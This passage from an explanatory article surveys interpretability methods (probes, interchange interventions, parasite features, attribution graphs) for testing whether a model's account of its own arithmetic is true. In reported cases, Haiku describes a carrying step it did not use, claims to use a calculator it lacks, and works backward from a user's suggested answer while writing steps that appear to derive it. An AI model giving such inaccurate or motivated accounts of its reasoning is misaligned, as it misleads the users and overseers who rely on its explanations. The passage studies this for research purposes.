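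The effect was tiny, however. On the addition problems, *a* + *b* accounted for 0.6 percent of the remaining variation and *a* − *b* for 0.4 percent. A more basic difficulty is that *a* + *b* equals the answer plus *c*, so a model that had found the answer some other way and still held *c* could show the same pattern. Replacing *a* + *b* changed the digit as predicted in about 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for a random replacement. That effect is too large to dismiss but too small to establish that the model used *a* + *b*. If Ouro reported that it had first added 30 and 30, these results would not settle whether the report was true.

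The other case concerned a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models work out intermediate results only while writing a chain of thought. In their problems, *b* is the sum or difference of two digits, and the answer combines *b* with a third digit. An ordinary probe read *b* with 64 percent accuracy before Qwen2.5-7B had written any steps, which looks like evidence against the claim. The activations did combine the two digits in a way that separate copies of them could not explain, but the test that swaps the operation was inconclusive.

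Merin's tests showed more when the model answered directly. Merin took the activations at the five positions between the equation for *b* and the token just before the answer, and replaced them in every layer with those from a partner problem. Some pairs of problems had the same answer but different values of *b*, so carrying over the partner's *b* would produce an answer that neither problem had. The replacement produced that answer in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs, compared with 88 to 90 percent when Merin replaced the original digit. The model evidently didn't pass *b* along as a separate value. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer in 8 percent of cases, just under Merin's threshold, so the model may have started on the answer slightly early. With a chain of thought, the tests couldn't show whether the model already had *b* before writing the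 steps.

### What probes have found about carries and digit sums

Yan concludes that Llama-3 first recognises the form of the sum, then works out carries and the total, then represents the separate digits of the result, and finally prepares the output. Yan also says that probes can't show whether the model uses any of this information, or whether it follows a carrying procedure.

Copies of the input digits could explain the carry results. Yan's prompts were bare sums, and Merin's ordinary probe read both numbers almost perfectly in prompts of that kind, though in a different model. In Yan's test for the form of a sum, a probe had to tell 45 + 23 from 23 + 45, which requires comparing the two numbers. The probe could do this for four-digit numbers by about layer 14, so information about both numbers had reached the last token by the time carries started to become readable. Probing each layer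 for the individual input digits would have shown whether the carry appeared later than the digits did.

The order of the stages is also doubtful. Yan's probes for the total chose among sums in a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. These probes reached nearly 100 percent accuracy at layer 19, as did the probes for the carries. But separate probes for the digits of the result, including the last digit, levelled off only after layer 28. The digit probes had 1,000 problems across all ten possible digits, while the probes for the total had 400 problems for each possible sum. The apparent third stage may be partly due to the digit probes' smaller training set and wider range of sums.

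Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B a harder task, adding three ten-digit numbers. They trained linear probes on the last of its 36 layers, just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer:

| Value | Accuracy | Guessing | Could copies of the input digits explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the column's sum | 98.6% | 10% | No |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% | 33% | Yes |
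| Digit the model writes | 98.8% | 10% | No, but it is about to write it |
| Correct digit | 94.9% | 10% | No, but it usually matches the written digit |

The first row is the best evidence in either study that a model adds the digits of a column. But the digit in the answer is the column's sum plus the carry, so any two of these three values determine the third, and readings from the last layer can't show which the model worked out first. The order of layers doesn't help either, because the column's sum, the correct digit and the written digit all suddenly became readable at layer 24, and the carry peaked near the same layer.

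Wen and colleagues argue that the model doesn't pass a carry from column to column. In their account it estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and rounds it down. If *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the one after that, and so on, the carry potential is

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of the potential is slightly noisy, the model should make mistakes mainly where the potential is close to a whole number. The measured errors followed that pattern well. The estimated noise grew from 0.05 when adding three numbers to 0.25 when adding five.

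A probe estimated the potential well enough to give the right carry 92 percent of the time. But the potential is a weighted total of the input digits, so a linear probe can compute it from copies of those digits. The pattern of errors is better evidence because it comes from the model's own answers, but it also resembles the errors of one-digit lookahead, since both methods tend to fail when the neighbouring digits leave the carry in doubt. If Wen and colleagues are right, a model that reported carrying would be partly right. It would have something that acts as a carry, but it would get it by estimating everything to the right, without working through the columns in turn.

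To test whether the model used the carry, Wen and colleagues took cases where the column's digits gave a 3 before the carry was added. They pushed the activations from the average for "carry 1, write 4" towards the average for "carry 2, write 5", and the model switched from 4 to 5. Cases close to the boundary needed a smaller push, as their account predicts. But the two averages differ in the written digit as well as the carry, so the push may have just made the last layer write a 5. A matched control would change the carry and keep the written digit the same, for example by comparing a 4 made from a 3 and a carry of 1 with a 4 made from a 2 and a carry of 2.

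They also used the probes to correct the model's answers, which raised its accuracy on individual digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. They call this a causal validation. The improvement shows that the activations contain information the model failed to turn into a correct digit. But the probes did the final addition in the model's place, so the result can't show how the model normally uses that information.

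### What a probe adds to the case for or against a report

Finding a carry does little to support Haiku's report, because a probe would probably find one under either method. If, for example, a probe found a carry in 95 percent of networks that carry and 80 percent of those that use two paths, finding one would favour carrying by only 1.2 to 1, while failing to find one would favour the two paths by 4 to 1.

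Failing to find a value may therefore be more informative than finding it, provided the value is really absent and the test didn't just miss it. The tester should use minimal pairs to check that the digits are readable at the same place, and should search other layers and positions, since the model may hold the carry at one token and use it from there. It also helps to look for values that other methods imply, such as the 96 that a model would reach by adding 60 before subtracting 1. If the model uses that method, 96 should be easier to read than numbers such as 94 that no plausible method needs.

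The order in which values appear can also be evidence against a report. Haiku described a carry that went into the tens sum. If the tens digit, 9, were readable several layers before the carry, the carry could hardly have helped produce it. To compare the two, the tester has to train the probes on equally large sets of equally varied sums and allow for their different chance levels.

Probes can also help choose where to intervene. At only a few of a model's layers and positions will a probe find information about the carry beyond what copies of the digits provide, and those are sensible places to try changing it. The probe's direction is a less reliable guide to what to change there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped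 the answer up to 27 percent of the time. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6 percent of the time, and removing random ones flipped it 1 percent of the time.

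## Swapping internal values to see which procedure responds

A probe can find a carry that the model never uses, so a tester also needs to change the carry and check whether the answer changes as it would under the claimed procedure. Interchange interventions do this by replacing the model's internal values for the carry with those from a second sum.

The tester picks two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The tester runs the model on the source and records the activations that seem to hold the value, then runs the model on the base, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones. The tester then works through the claimed procedure by hand on the base, changing only that value to the one from the source, and compares the result with the model's answer.

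*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of studying models' internals, points out that values taken from a second input are ones the model actually produces, whereas setting activations to zero or adding noise may put the model in a state it would never reach. The combination of old and new values can still be unusual.

### What each method predicts for 36 + 59

In this example, 36 + 59 is the base, 12 + 24 is the source, and we swap only the result for the ones. The predictions below are calculated, and nobody has reported this experiment on Haiku.

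If the model carries, the swapped value is the ones sum, which is 6 in the source. The last digit becomes 6 with no carry, so the tens are 3 + 5 and the answer is 86. If the model uses the two-path method, the swap changes only the last digit. The estimate stays near 95, so the answer is 96, the nearest number ending in 6. If the swap accidentally transferred the source's whole answer, the model would output 36, and if the swap had no effect, it would still output 95.

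The choice of source matters more than it might seem:

| Source | Ones sum | Carrying predicts | Two paths predict | Whole answer moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 24 | 6 | 86 | 96 | 36 |
| 12 + 34 | 6 | 86 | 96 | 46 |
| 18 + 28 | 16 | 96 | 96 | 46 |
| 12 + 23 | 5 | 85 | 95 | 35 |

If the source were 12 + 24, an answer of 36 would be hard to interpret because 36 is also the first number in the base, and the model might have copied it. The source 12 + 34 avoids this problem. The source 12 + 23 would be a poor choice because the two-path method would predict 95, which is also the answer if the swap does nothing.

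An answer of 86 could mislead too. The source sums are much smaller than 95, and if the swap also transferred some information about their size, it could lower the estimate by about 10. A two-path model would then also answer 86. The sources 12 + 34 and 18 + 28 control for this because both add up to 46, but only 18 + 28 has a carry. If the model carries, they should give 86 and 96 respectively. If the swap is transferring size, they should give roughly the same answer.

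A model that carries can still answer 96 when the tester swaps in a value from 12 + 34. This happens if the swapped place holds only the last digit of the ones sum and the carry has already gone to the tens. The swap then changes the 5 to a 6 but leaves the carry at 1. Before counting 96 as evidence against carrying, the tester would have to search the other places where the ones sum might be.

### Scoring many swaps

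A single swap could succeed by luck, so researchers repeat it over many pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{F\leftarrow N(s)}(b)=A_{V\leftarrow A(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of pairs, *b* is the base and *s* is the source. *N* is the network, and *F* is the part of its activations that the tester swaps. *A* is the hypothesised procedure, and *V* is the quantity in it that *F* should hold. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 100 percent means the procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network for these swaps, in the sense that Geiger, Harding and Icard use to decide whether a coarse description is true.

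A score well below 100 percent can be worse than it sounds. Suppose a tester swaps the carry between random two-digit sums. In 45 percent of such sums the ones produce a carry, so the base and the source have the same carry about half the time:

$$0.45^2+0.55^2=0.505$$

In those pairs the predicted answer is the ordinary answer, so a swap that does nothing would score 50.5 percent on a model that always adds correctly. Only pairs on which carrying and its rival predict different answers are worth counting, because the others don't change the odds between the two procedures.

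### Learning which activations to swap

The difficulty is finding *F*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers at each position, and information about the ones sum may be spread over many of them and mixed with other information. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, looks for a few directions in this space that carry the chosen quantity. The tester:

1. chooses a layer, a position and a number of directions, *k*;
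2. makes pairs of inputs and works out the answer that the hypothesised procedure predicts after each swap;
3. starts with arbitrary directions, performs the swaps, and gradually adjusts the directions to make the predicted answers more probable, leaving the model itself unchanged;
4. measures the IIA on new pairs.

The swap itself is

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}_b+R\,(R^\top\mathbf{h}_s-R^\top\mathbf{h}_b)$$

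where **h**_b and **h**_s are the activations for the base and the source. The *k* columns of *R* are the directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Multiplying by *R*ᵀ gives one reading per direction. The formula replaces the base's readings with the source's and leaves the activations alone in every other direction.

In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, DAS was the best method for locating a hypothesised quantity. But the third step trains the directions to produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts. A high IIA may therefore mean that the model uses the quantity, or that the training found another way to produce those answers.

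### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used swaps to distinguish two methods that give the same answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model could reach February by moving six places round a circle of twelve months, or by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The circle was a reasonable guess because earlier researchers had found months arranged in a circle in models' activations, and small networks that learn to add on a clock use circles too.

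Llama's errors were a first hint that it might not be counting around a circle. If it were, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Llama was right every time the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 percent of the time when it had to go past December. The questions went up to 24 months, though, so Llama may have missed some of them just because the numbers were larger.

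Feucht and colleagues then applied DAS at the last token of the question. Just before the part of layer 18 that processes each position separately, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer 93.4 percent of the time, and swapping the number of months did so 97.5 percent of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the resulting month now worked 85.2 percent of the time. The model evidently combines the month and the number there, but it would have to do so under either method, so these scores don't distinguish the circle from the sum.

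Swaps between different kinds of question can distinguish the two methods. One such swap puts the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months. If Llama works with numbers, it should answer February whichever months the question mentions. For sums up to 24, swaps like this gave the predicted month about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly.

In the other direction, they took the result of "six months after August" and put it into an unrelated sum. Llama should then answer 14. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 may appear because sums of months never reach 100, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds when it works with months.

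The most informative comparison is between questions with the same answer. Six months after March and nine months after December are both September, but the sums are 9 and 21. If Llama counted around a circle, both would end at the same point, so swapping either result into a sum should have the same effect. But Llama gave different numbers after the two swaps, as it did for other such pairs.

Llama often added correctly even when it got the month wrong. It failed on some questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers swapped the internal results from the failed questions into ordinary sums, the correct total appeared 63 percent of the time. In those cases, Llama probably made the mistake when converting the total to a month.

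Moving a result from a month question to a sum shows that the 14 is present while Llama works on the month question, though Llama might not use it there. Moving a result from a sum to a month question shows that the later layers can turn a 14 into February. The researchers trained the directions for each kind of question separately, so the training never rewarded a 14 in response to a month question. That makes it hard to dismiss these results as a product of that training.

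The evidence for days of the week is weaker. With Monday counted as 1, the swaps gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, so Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5 instead. In another experiment, counting from Saturday as 0 worked best. They admit that this is messy and that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Months needed no such adjustment.

### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the individual neurons that do the adding. They selected those in layer 18 whose output lay largely in the directions DAS had found for the result of a sum. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that part of the layer. The same selection for months gave 16 neurons, all among the 28.

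| Task | All neurons on | The 28 switched off | Only the 28 left on in that part of layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |

The neurons fall into groups that repeat their response every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, responds in much the same way to 4, 14 and 24. No group has the period of 12 that one would expect if the model were moving round a circle of months. Switching off just the two neurons with a period of 2, which register whether the total is odd or even, made the model more likely to give a neighbouring month.

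This arrangement somewhat resembles the two paths in Haiku, since the short periods help determine the last digit and the long ones help determine the approximate size. It also shows that a phrase like "base-10 addition", which Feucht and colleagues use, leaves much of the method unspecified. The periods fit a base-10 system, but the neurons work on all of them at once, and the experiments didn't test for a carry.

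The researchers also changed the total directly. For "four months after March", they shifted the activations to represent 6 instead of 7 and expected the model to answer June. They had learned the directions for these shifts only from ordinary sums. The shifts worked well on average, but they had to be ten times larger than the model's normal signal, and they largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". This experiment is not strong enough to rely on alone, but its results agree with those of the swaps.

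Feucht and colleagues didn't ask Llama how it had found the month, so their study tests which method the model used but not whether it reports that method correctly. The results still show which reports would be true. "August is month 8, and 8 plus 6 is 14" would fit the evidence, but "I counted forward from September to February" would not. The results can't confirm or rule out "Then I subtracted 12", because the researchers didn't study how the model converts 14 to February. They also caution that other models may work differently.

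### A flexible enough map can match any procedure

DAS looks for linear directions in the activations, but models may store some quantities in more complicated ways. A tester might therefore allow a more flexible *alignment map*, the rule that translates activations into the quantities of the hypothesised procedure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom can make the test worthless. Under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any procedure for solving it.

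Two of the assumptions explain why: different inputs always produce different activations, and every possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it. An unrestricted map can therefore, in principle, identify both inputs exactly from their activations, compute the answer the hypothesised procedure would give after the swap, and set the activations to produce that answer. The tester then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed. For a model that adds correctly, carrying and the two-path method could both score 100 percent.

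The researchers showed that such maps can be learned. They used He and colleagues' name-completion task and a procedure that first records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, untrained Pythia models with random weights reached an IIA of 100 percent. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible enough map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage.

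The same study provides two partial replies. Scores from maps restricted to straight directions tracked the model's real performance much more closely, and were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. The flexible map also scored poorly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training, which suggests that it had memorised the names. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring straight directions, and even the restricted maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

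### Spurious matches with simple maps

Restricting the map doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps, which only rotate, stretch and combine directions, can link two unrelated parts of a model.

They start with a thought experiment in which an English model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but connects it to nothing, so it can't affect what the model writes. A tester then swaps activations along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls singular and plural verbs. The base is a sentence about a man and the source is one about a woman, so the neuron's values differ by 2. The swap shifts the base's activations by 1 along each of the two directions. The change in the neuron has no effect,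 but the change in the other direction pushes the verb towards "are". The tester might conclude that the model makes verbs plural for women, although the subject's gender doesn't affect its verbs.

A *parasite feature* is a false match of this kind. It needs one direction that separates the inputs, such as sums with and without a carry, and another that changes the output. The conditions are not very demanding. Suppose the two groups of inputs are at least 2*δ* apart along the separating direction, and inputs within a group differ by at most *s*. Along the output direction, a push of *M* is always enough to change the answer, and a push smaller than *g* never is. The map multiplies the difference it reads by some factor *λ* and adds the result to the output direction. It needs

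$$2\delta\lambda>M\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\lambda<g$$

so that swaps between groups change the answer and swaps within a group don't. A suitable *λ* exists whenever

$$\frac{M}{2\delta}<\frac{g}{s}$$

that is, whenever the groups are far enough apart and compact enough. Nothing in this condition requires the model itself to connect the two directions. A pure rotation can't amplify the difference, so it needs stricter conditions, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that it can be fooled as well.

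### A carry that Llama doesn't seem to use

The same study found a parasite feature in two-digit addition, again in Llama-3.1-8B. The hypothesised procedure was ordinary carrying, as described in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The base prompt, "The sum of 27 and 64 is", has the answer 91 and requires a carry, while the source prompt, "The sum of 18 and 11 is", has the answer 29 and requires none. If the model uses this procedure, replacing only the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

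Llama gets more than 99 percent of such sums right, but rotations alone had not found a carry that could be swapped. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore tried a slightly more flexible map. It rotates the activations, then applies a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates, and the swap replaces one of those two. They trained it on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the question and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The new map succeeded, working best at layer 20, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that Llama adds by carrying.

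Three further checks supported the opposite conclusion. In the first, the researchers moved sums to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. The unaltered sums all lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers made the same kind of map for a feature that the model does use, whether a subject is singular or plural. There, the unaltered singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

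In a second check, the researchers removed the plane altogether. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 percent on average. If the model relied on this carry, removing the plane should have made nearly half the sums wrong. The result isn't conclusive because, as the researchers acknowledge, models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

In the third and most convincing check, the researchers trained the same kind of map to use the carry to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Each map worked at least 96.6 percent of the time. With a shift of 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 would give 88. No sensible method of addition works this way. Since the search succeeds just as well for absurd procedures, its success with a shift of 10 is almost no evidence that Llama carries.

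It also isn't evidence that Llama doesn't carry. As the researchers note, the model may represent a carry in a way that this kind of map can't isolate.

Researchers were debating such false matches before this study. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work by combining a direction that has no effect on the output and a dormant one that the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also overlap with directions that have no effect, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that a match is false. Parasite features are harder to defend as genuine, because the model clearly doesn't link gender to verb number, or a carry to a shift of 3.

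### Which safeguards catch which errors

Starting with the simplest map is sensible because a simple map is less likely to produce a match that doesn't reflect how the model works. But if the simple map fails, the model may still store the value in a form that the map can't capture. Testers can report scores for several kinds of map so that readers can see how flexible the map had to be to produce the result.

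Testing on new inputs detects maps that have memorised their training examples, as the flexible map did with names. It doesn't detect parasite features, such as the false carry, which passed a test on 1,000 new pairs. In another experiment, researchers used a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) to change the model's judgement of whether the sentence was positive or negative, and this worked on words that weren't in the map's training examples. New *kinds* of input, as in the swaps between months and sums, are a harder test, because there is no obvious reason why a false link that produces the right month would also produce the right number in a different task.

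The best protection against false matches is to run the same search on procedures that nobody thinks the model uses. For Haiku's report, a tester could train one map to make the carry change the answer by 10 and others to make it change the answer by 3 or 7, with the same amount of freedom and training. The results would support the report only if the map for 10 did clearly better than the others. Another useful comparison is to run the search on a model with random weights, which hasn't learned any method.

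Agreement between independent methods also strengthens the evidence, provided they could have disagreed. In the months study, switching off 28 neurons lowered accuracy on sums by about 70 points, and the errors, the swaps and the neurons' periods all fit the same explanation. In the carry experiment, removing the plane lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The comparison isn't exact, because removing 28 neurons is a larger change than removing a two-dimensional plane, but the gap between 70 points and 0.3 is too large for this to matter much.

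### How many swaps are enough?

An IIA is an estimate from a sample of pairs, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies one. If a tester fixes the number of swaps *n* in advance and draws the pairs independently, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. (Here *δ* is the chance of error, which has nothing to do with the distance between groups above.) For 95 percent confidence, a margin of 5 points takes 738 swaps and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445. Feucht and colleagues tested on 512 pairs, which gives a margin of 6 points, so their 85.2 percent for the resulting month could be anywhere from about 79 to 91 percent. That is still far too high to be chance.

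A tester who tries several settings and reports the best result needs a wider margin of error. If the tester tries eight different numbers of directions, a simple correction divides the 5 percent chance of error among the eight, which widens the margin for 512 pairs from 6 to 7.5 points. Searching every layer as well would widen it further.

Testers also tend to check the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes the ordinary margin of error too narrow. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, margins that remain valid however often the tester checks. The simplest kind needs many swaps. Another kind, which accounts for how much the results vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer in Asiaee's experiments. In one test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, it took 64 runs instead of 1,141 to establish that a simplified version of the network matched the original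 at least 90 percent of the time.

The score also depends on which swaps the tester chooses. When Asiaee swapped each unit of that simplified network with a probability of 10 percent, the network matched the original 99 percent of the time. At 50 percent, it matched 69 percent of the time. Testers who make a claim about a model's carry should therefore report how they chose the pairs and how many had different carries.

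Asiaee recommends comparing two procedures by scoring both on the same swaps, which usually gives a smaller margin of error than two separate tests. This would suit carrying and the two-path method well, since each swap of the ones sum yields a prediction from both. But the guarantee covers only the score, so the map that used a carry to shift Llama's answers by 3 would also receive a certificate. Asiaee says explicitly that the guarantee can't establish whether the procedure correctly describes the network.

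## Reconstructing the computation and comparing it with the report

Probes and swaps test for a quantity that the tester already has in mind, such as a carry, so they can miss a method that nobody has thought of. Researchers can instead trace which internal quantities led to an answer, without choosing a method in advance, and compare the result with the model's report. Lindsey and colleagues found the two paths behind Haiku's answer of 95 this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the technique in full. It produces an *attribution graph*, which shows, for one input, which internal features contributed to other features and to the answer.

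### How to make an attribution graph

A model's neurons are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the parts of the model that process each position separately. The substitute consists of *features*, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time. Many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 9. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

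A feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here **x** is the list of activations that layer *ℓ* receives, **a** gives the strengths of its features, and **ŷ** is the substitute's approximation of the layer's output. The matrices *W* hold the connection weights, and JumpReLU sets weak features to zero. Training minimizes the difference between the approximation and the real output, plus a penalty for activating many features at once.

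The imitation is never exact. For each prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret, so that the corrected version gives exactly the model's output. They also hold attention fixed at the pattern the real model used. The influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a* is the strength of the first feature and *w* is the weight of the connection. All the influences on a feature add up to its total input.

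A full graph can have millions of links. A pruning program removes the features and links that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace a group of features in the real model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They chose the labels and groups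 before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

Outside researchers can't do this with Haiku, whose internals are private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes the same kind of graph for models with public weights.

### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the features active at the equals sign. They also recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. In a plot of these responses, a feature for the approximate size of the sum shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits shows up as a regular grid.

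On the size path, a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. A second, somewhat more precise version of this path runs in parallel. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

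The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in an addition table. It looks like a step from the school method, but a network of this kind needs some such step whichever method it uses. Suppose a feature receives information about two numbers separately and adds it up. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is its total input for *x* + *y*, then

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

because each side contains the same four contributions. A feature for sums of 5 would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. The network therefore can't recognise a sum in one step and needs features for particular combinations first.

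### What the interventions tested

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened while the size path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had added the 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path.

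Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6 + 9 feature active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The model predicted that year, and when they replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This is good evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit, but it doesn't test whether the model carries. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 are more than 10, so the carry is 1 before and after the replacement, and a model that carried would also have answered 1998. Substituting a feature for 1 + 2 would have been more informative, because carrying would then give 1983, while the two-path method would give 1993, the year ending in 3 that is nearest to the estimate.

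Another result comes closer to testing whether Haiku carried the one. Suppressing the 6 + 9 feature in the original sum spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers. If the tens digit had depended on a carry from that feature, some answers should have been about 10 too low, but the range was too narrow for that. But the researchers suppressed features by reversing the sign of their activity, which doesn't normally happen in the model, so it's hard to know what a model that carries would have done.

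### The report, clause by clause

| Haiku's words | What the graph contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "I added the ones (6+9=15)" | A 6 + 9 feature that leads to a sum ending in 5 | Partial |
| "carried the 1" | No carry | None |
| "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | A rough addition of the whole numbers, alongside the last-digit path | None |
| "resulting in 95" | 95 | Full |

The first clause of the report is the easiest to defend, because Haiku has evidently memorised something like 6 + 9 = 15, as many people have. But the graph contains only the 5, and the rest of the report depends on the 1 in 15.

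The third clause is wrong about both the quantities and the order. Haiku's size path worked with numbers near 36 and near 60, and the model didn't add 3 and 5. The total from the size path already includes what a carry would have added, so a separate carry was unnecessary. The word "then" is also misleading because the two paths run in parallel.

The graph shows a route to the tens digit that doesn't use a carry, and the interventions support it. The report could be true only if the model also used a mechanism that the graph doesn't show. If the graph had left the tens digit unexplained, the missing carry would be weak evidence against the report, because the substitute might have failed to capture it.

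### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to check chains of thought. They found that Haiku worked out the square root, but they found no calculation for the cosine of 23,423. Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator for the cosine, but it didn't have one. The researchers couldn't rule out that their method missed a calculation, or that Haiku guessed based on which digits are likely.

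In a third problem, Haiku again needed the cosine of 23,423, which it would then multiply by 5. This time the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed Haiku dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Its written steps derived the answer from the cosine, although it had worked backward from the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8.

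The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Haiku always reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and by itself it shows that Haiku's answer to the cosine problem depended on the suggestion. The graph also shows how the suggestion led to the answer of 0.8.

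Conditions were favourable for the method because the researchers already had a clear idea of what they might find. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion, since that probably involves attention.

### Many small rules, or rotating circles?

Research on open models has produced several other accounts of addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules, rather than a single procedure. For example, when Llama-3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to remainders or to the range of one of the numbers. Each adds a little to the score for the correct answer, 158, and together they give it the highest score.

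To find the important neurons, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. The model could answer correctly with about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, when the researchers set the other neurons in the middle and late layers to their average values. They matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one rule. The criterion was fairly lenient, requiring only that the sums a neuron responded to most strongly have more than 60 percent overlap with the sums the rule covered.

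Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at similar models and found something that sounds much more orderly. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles:

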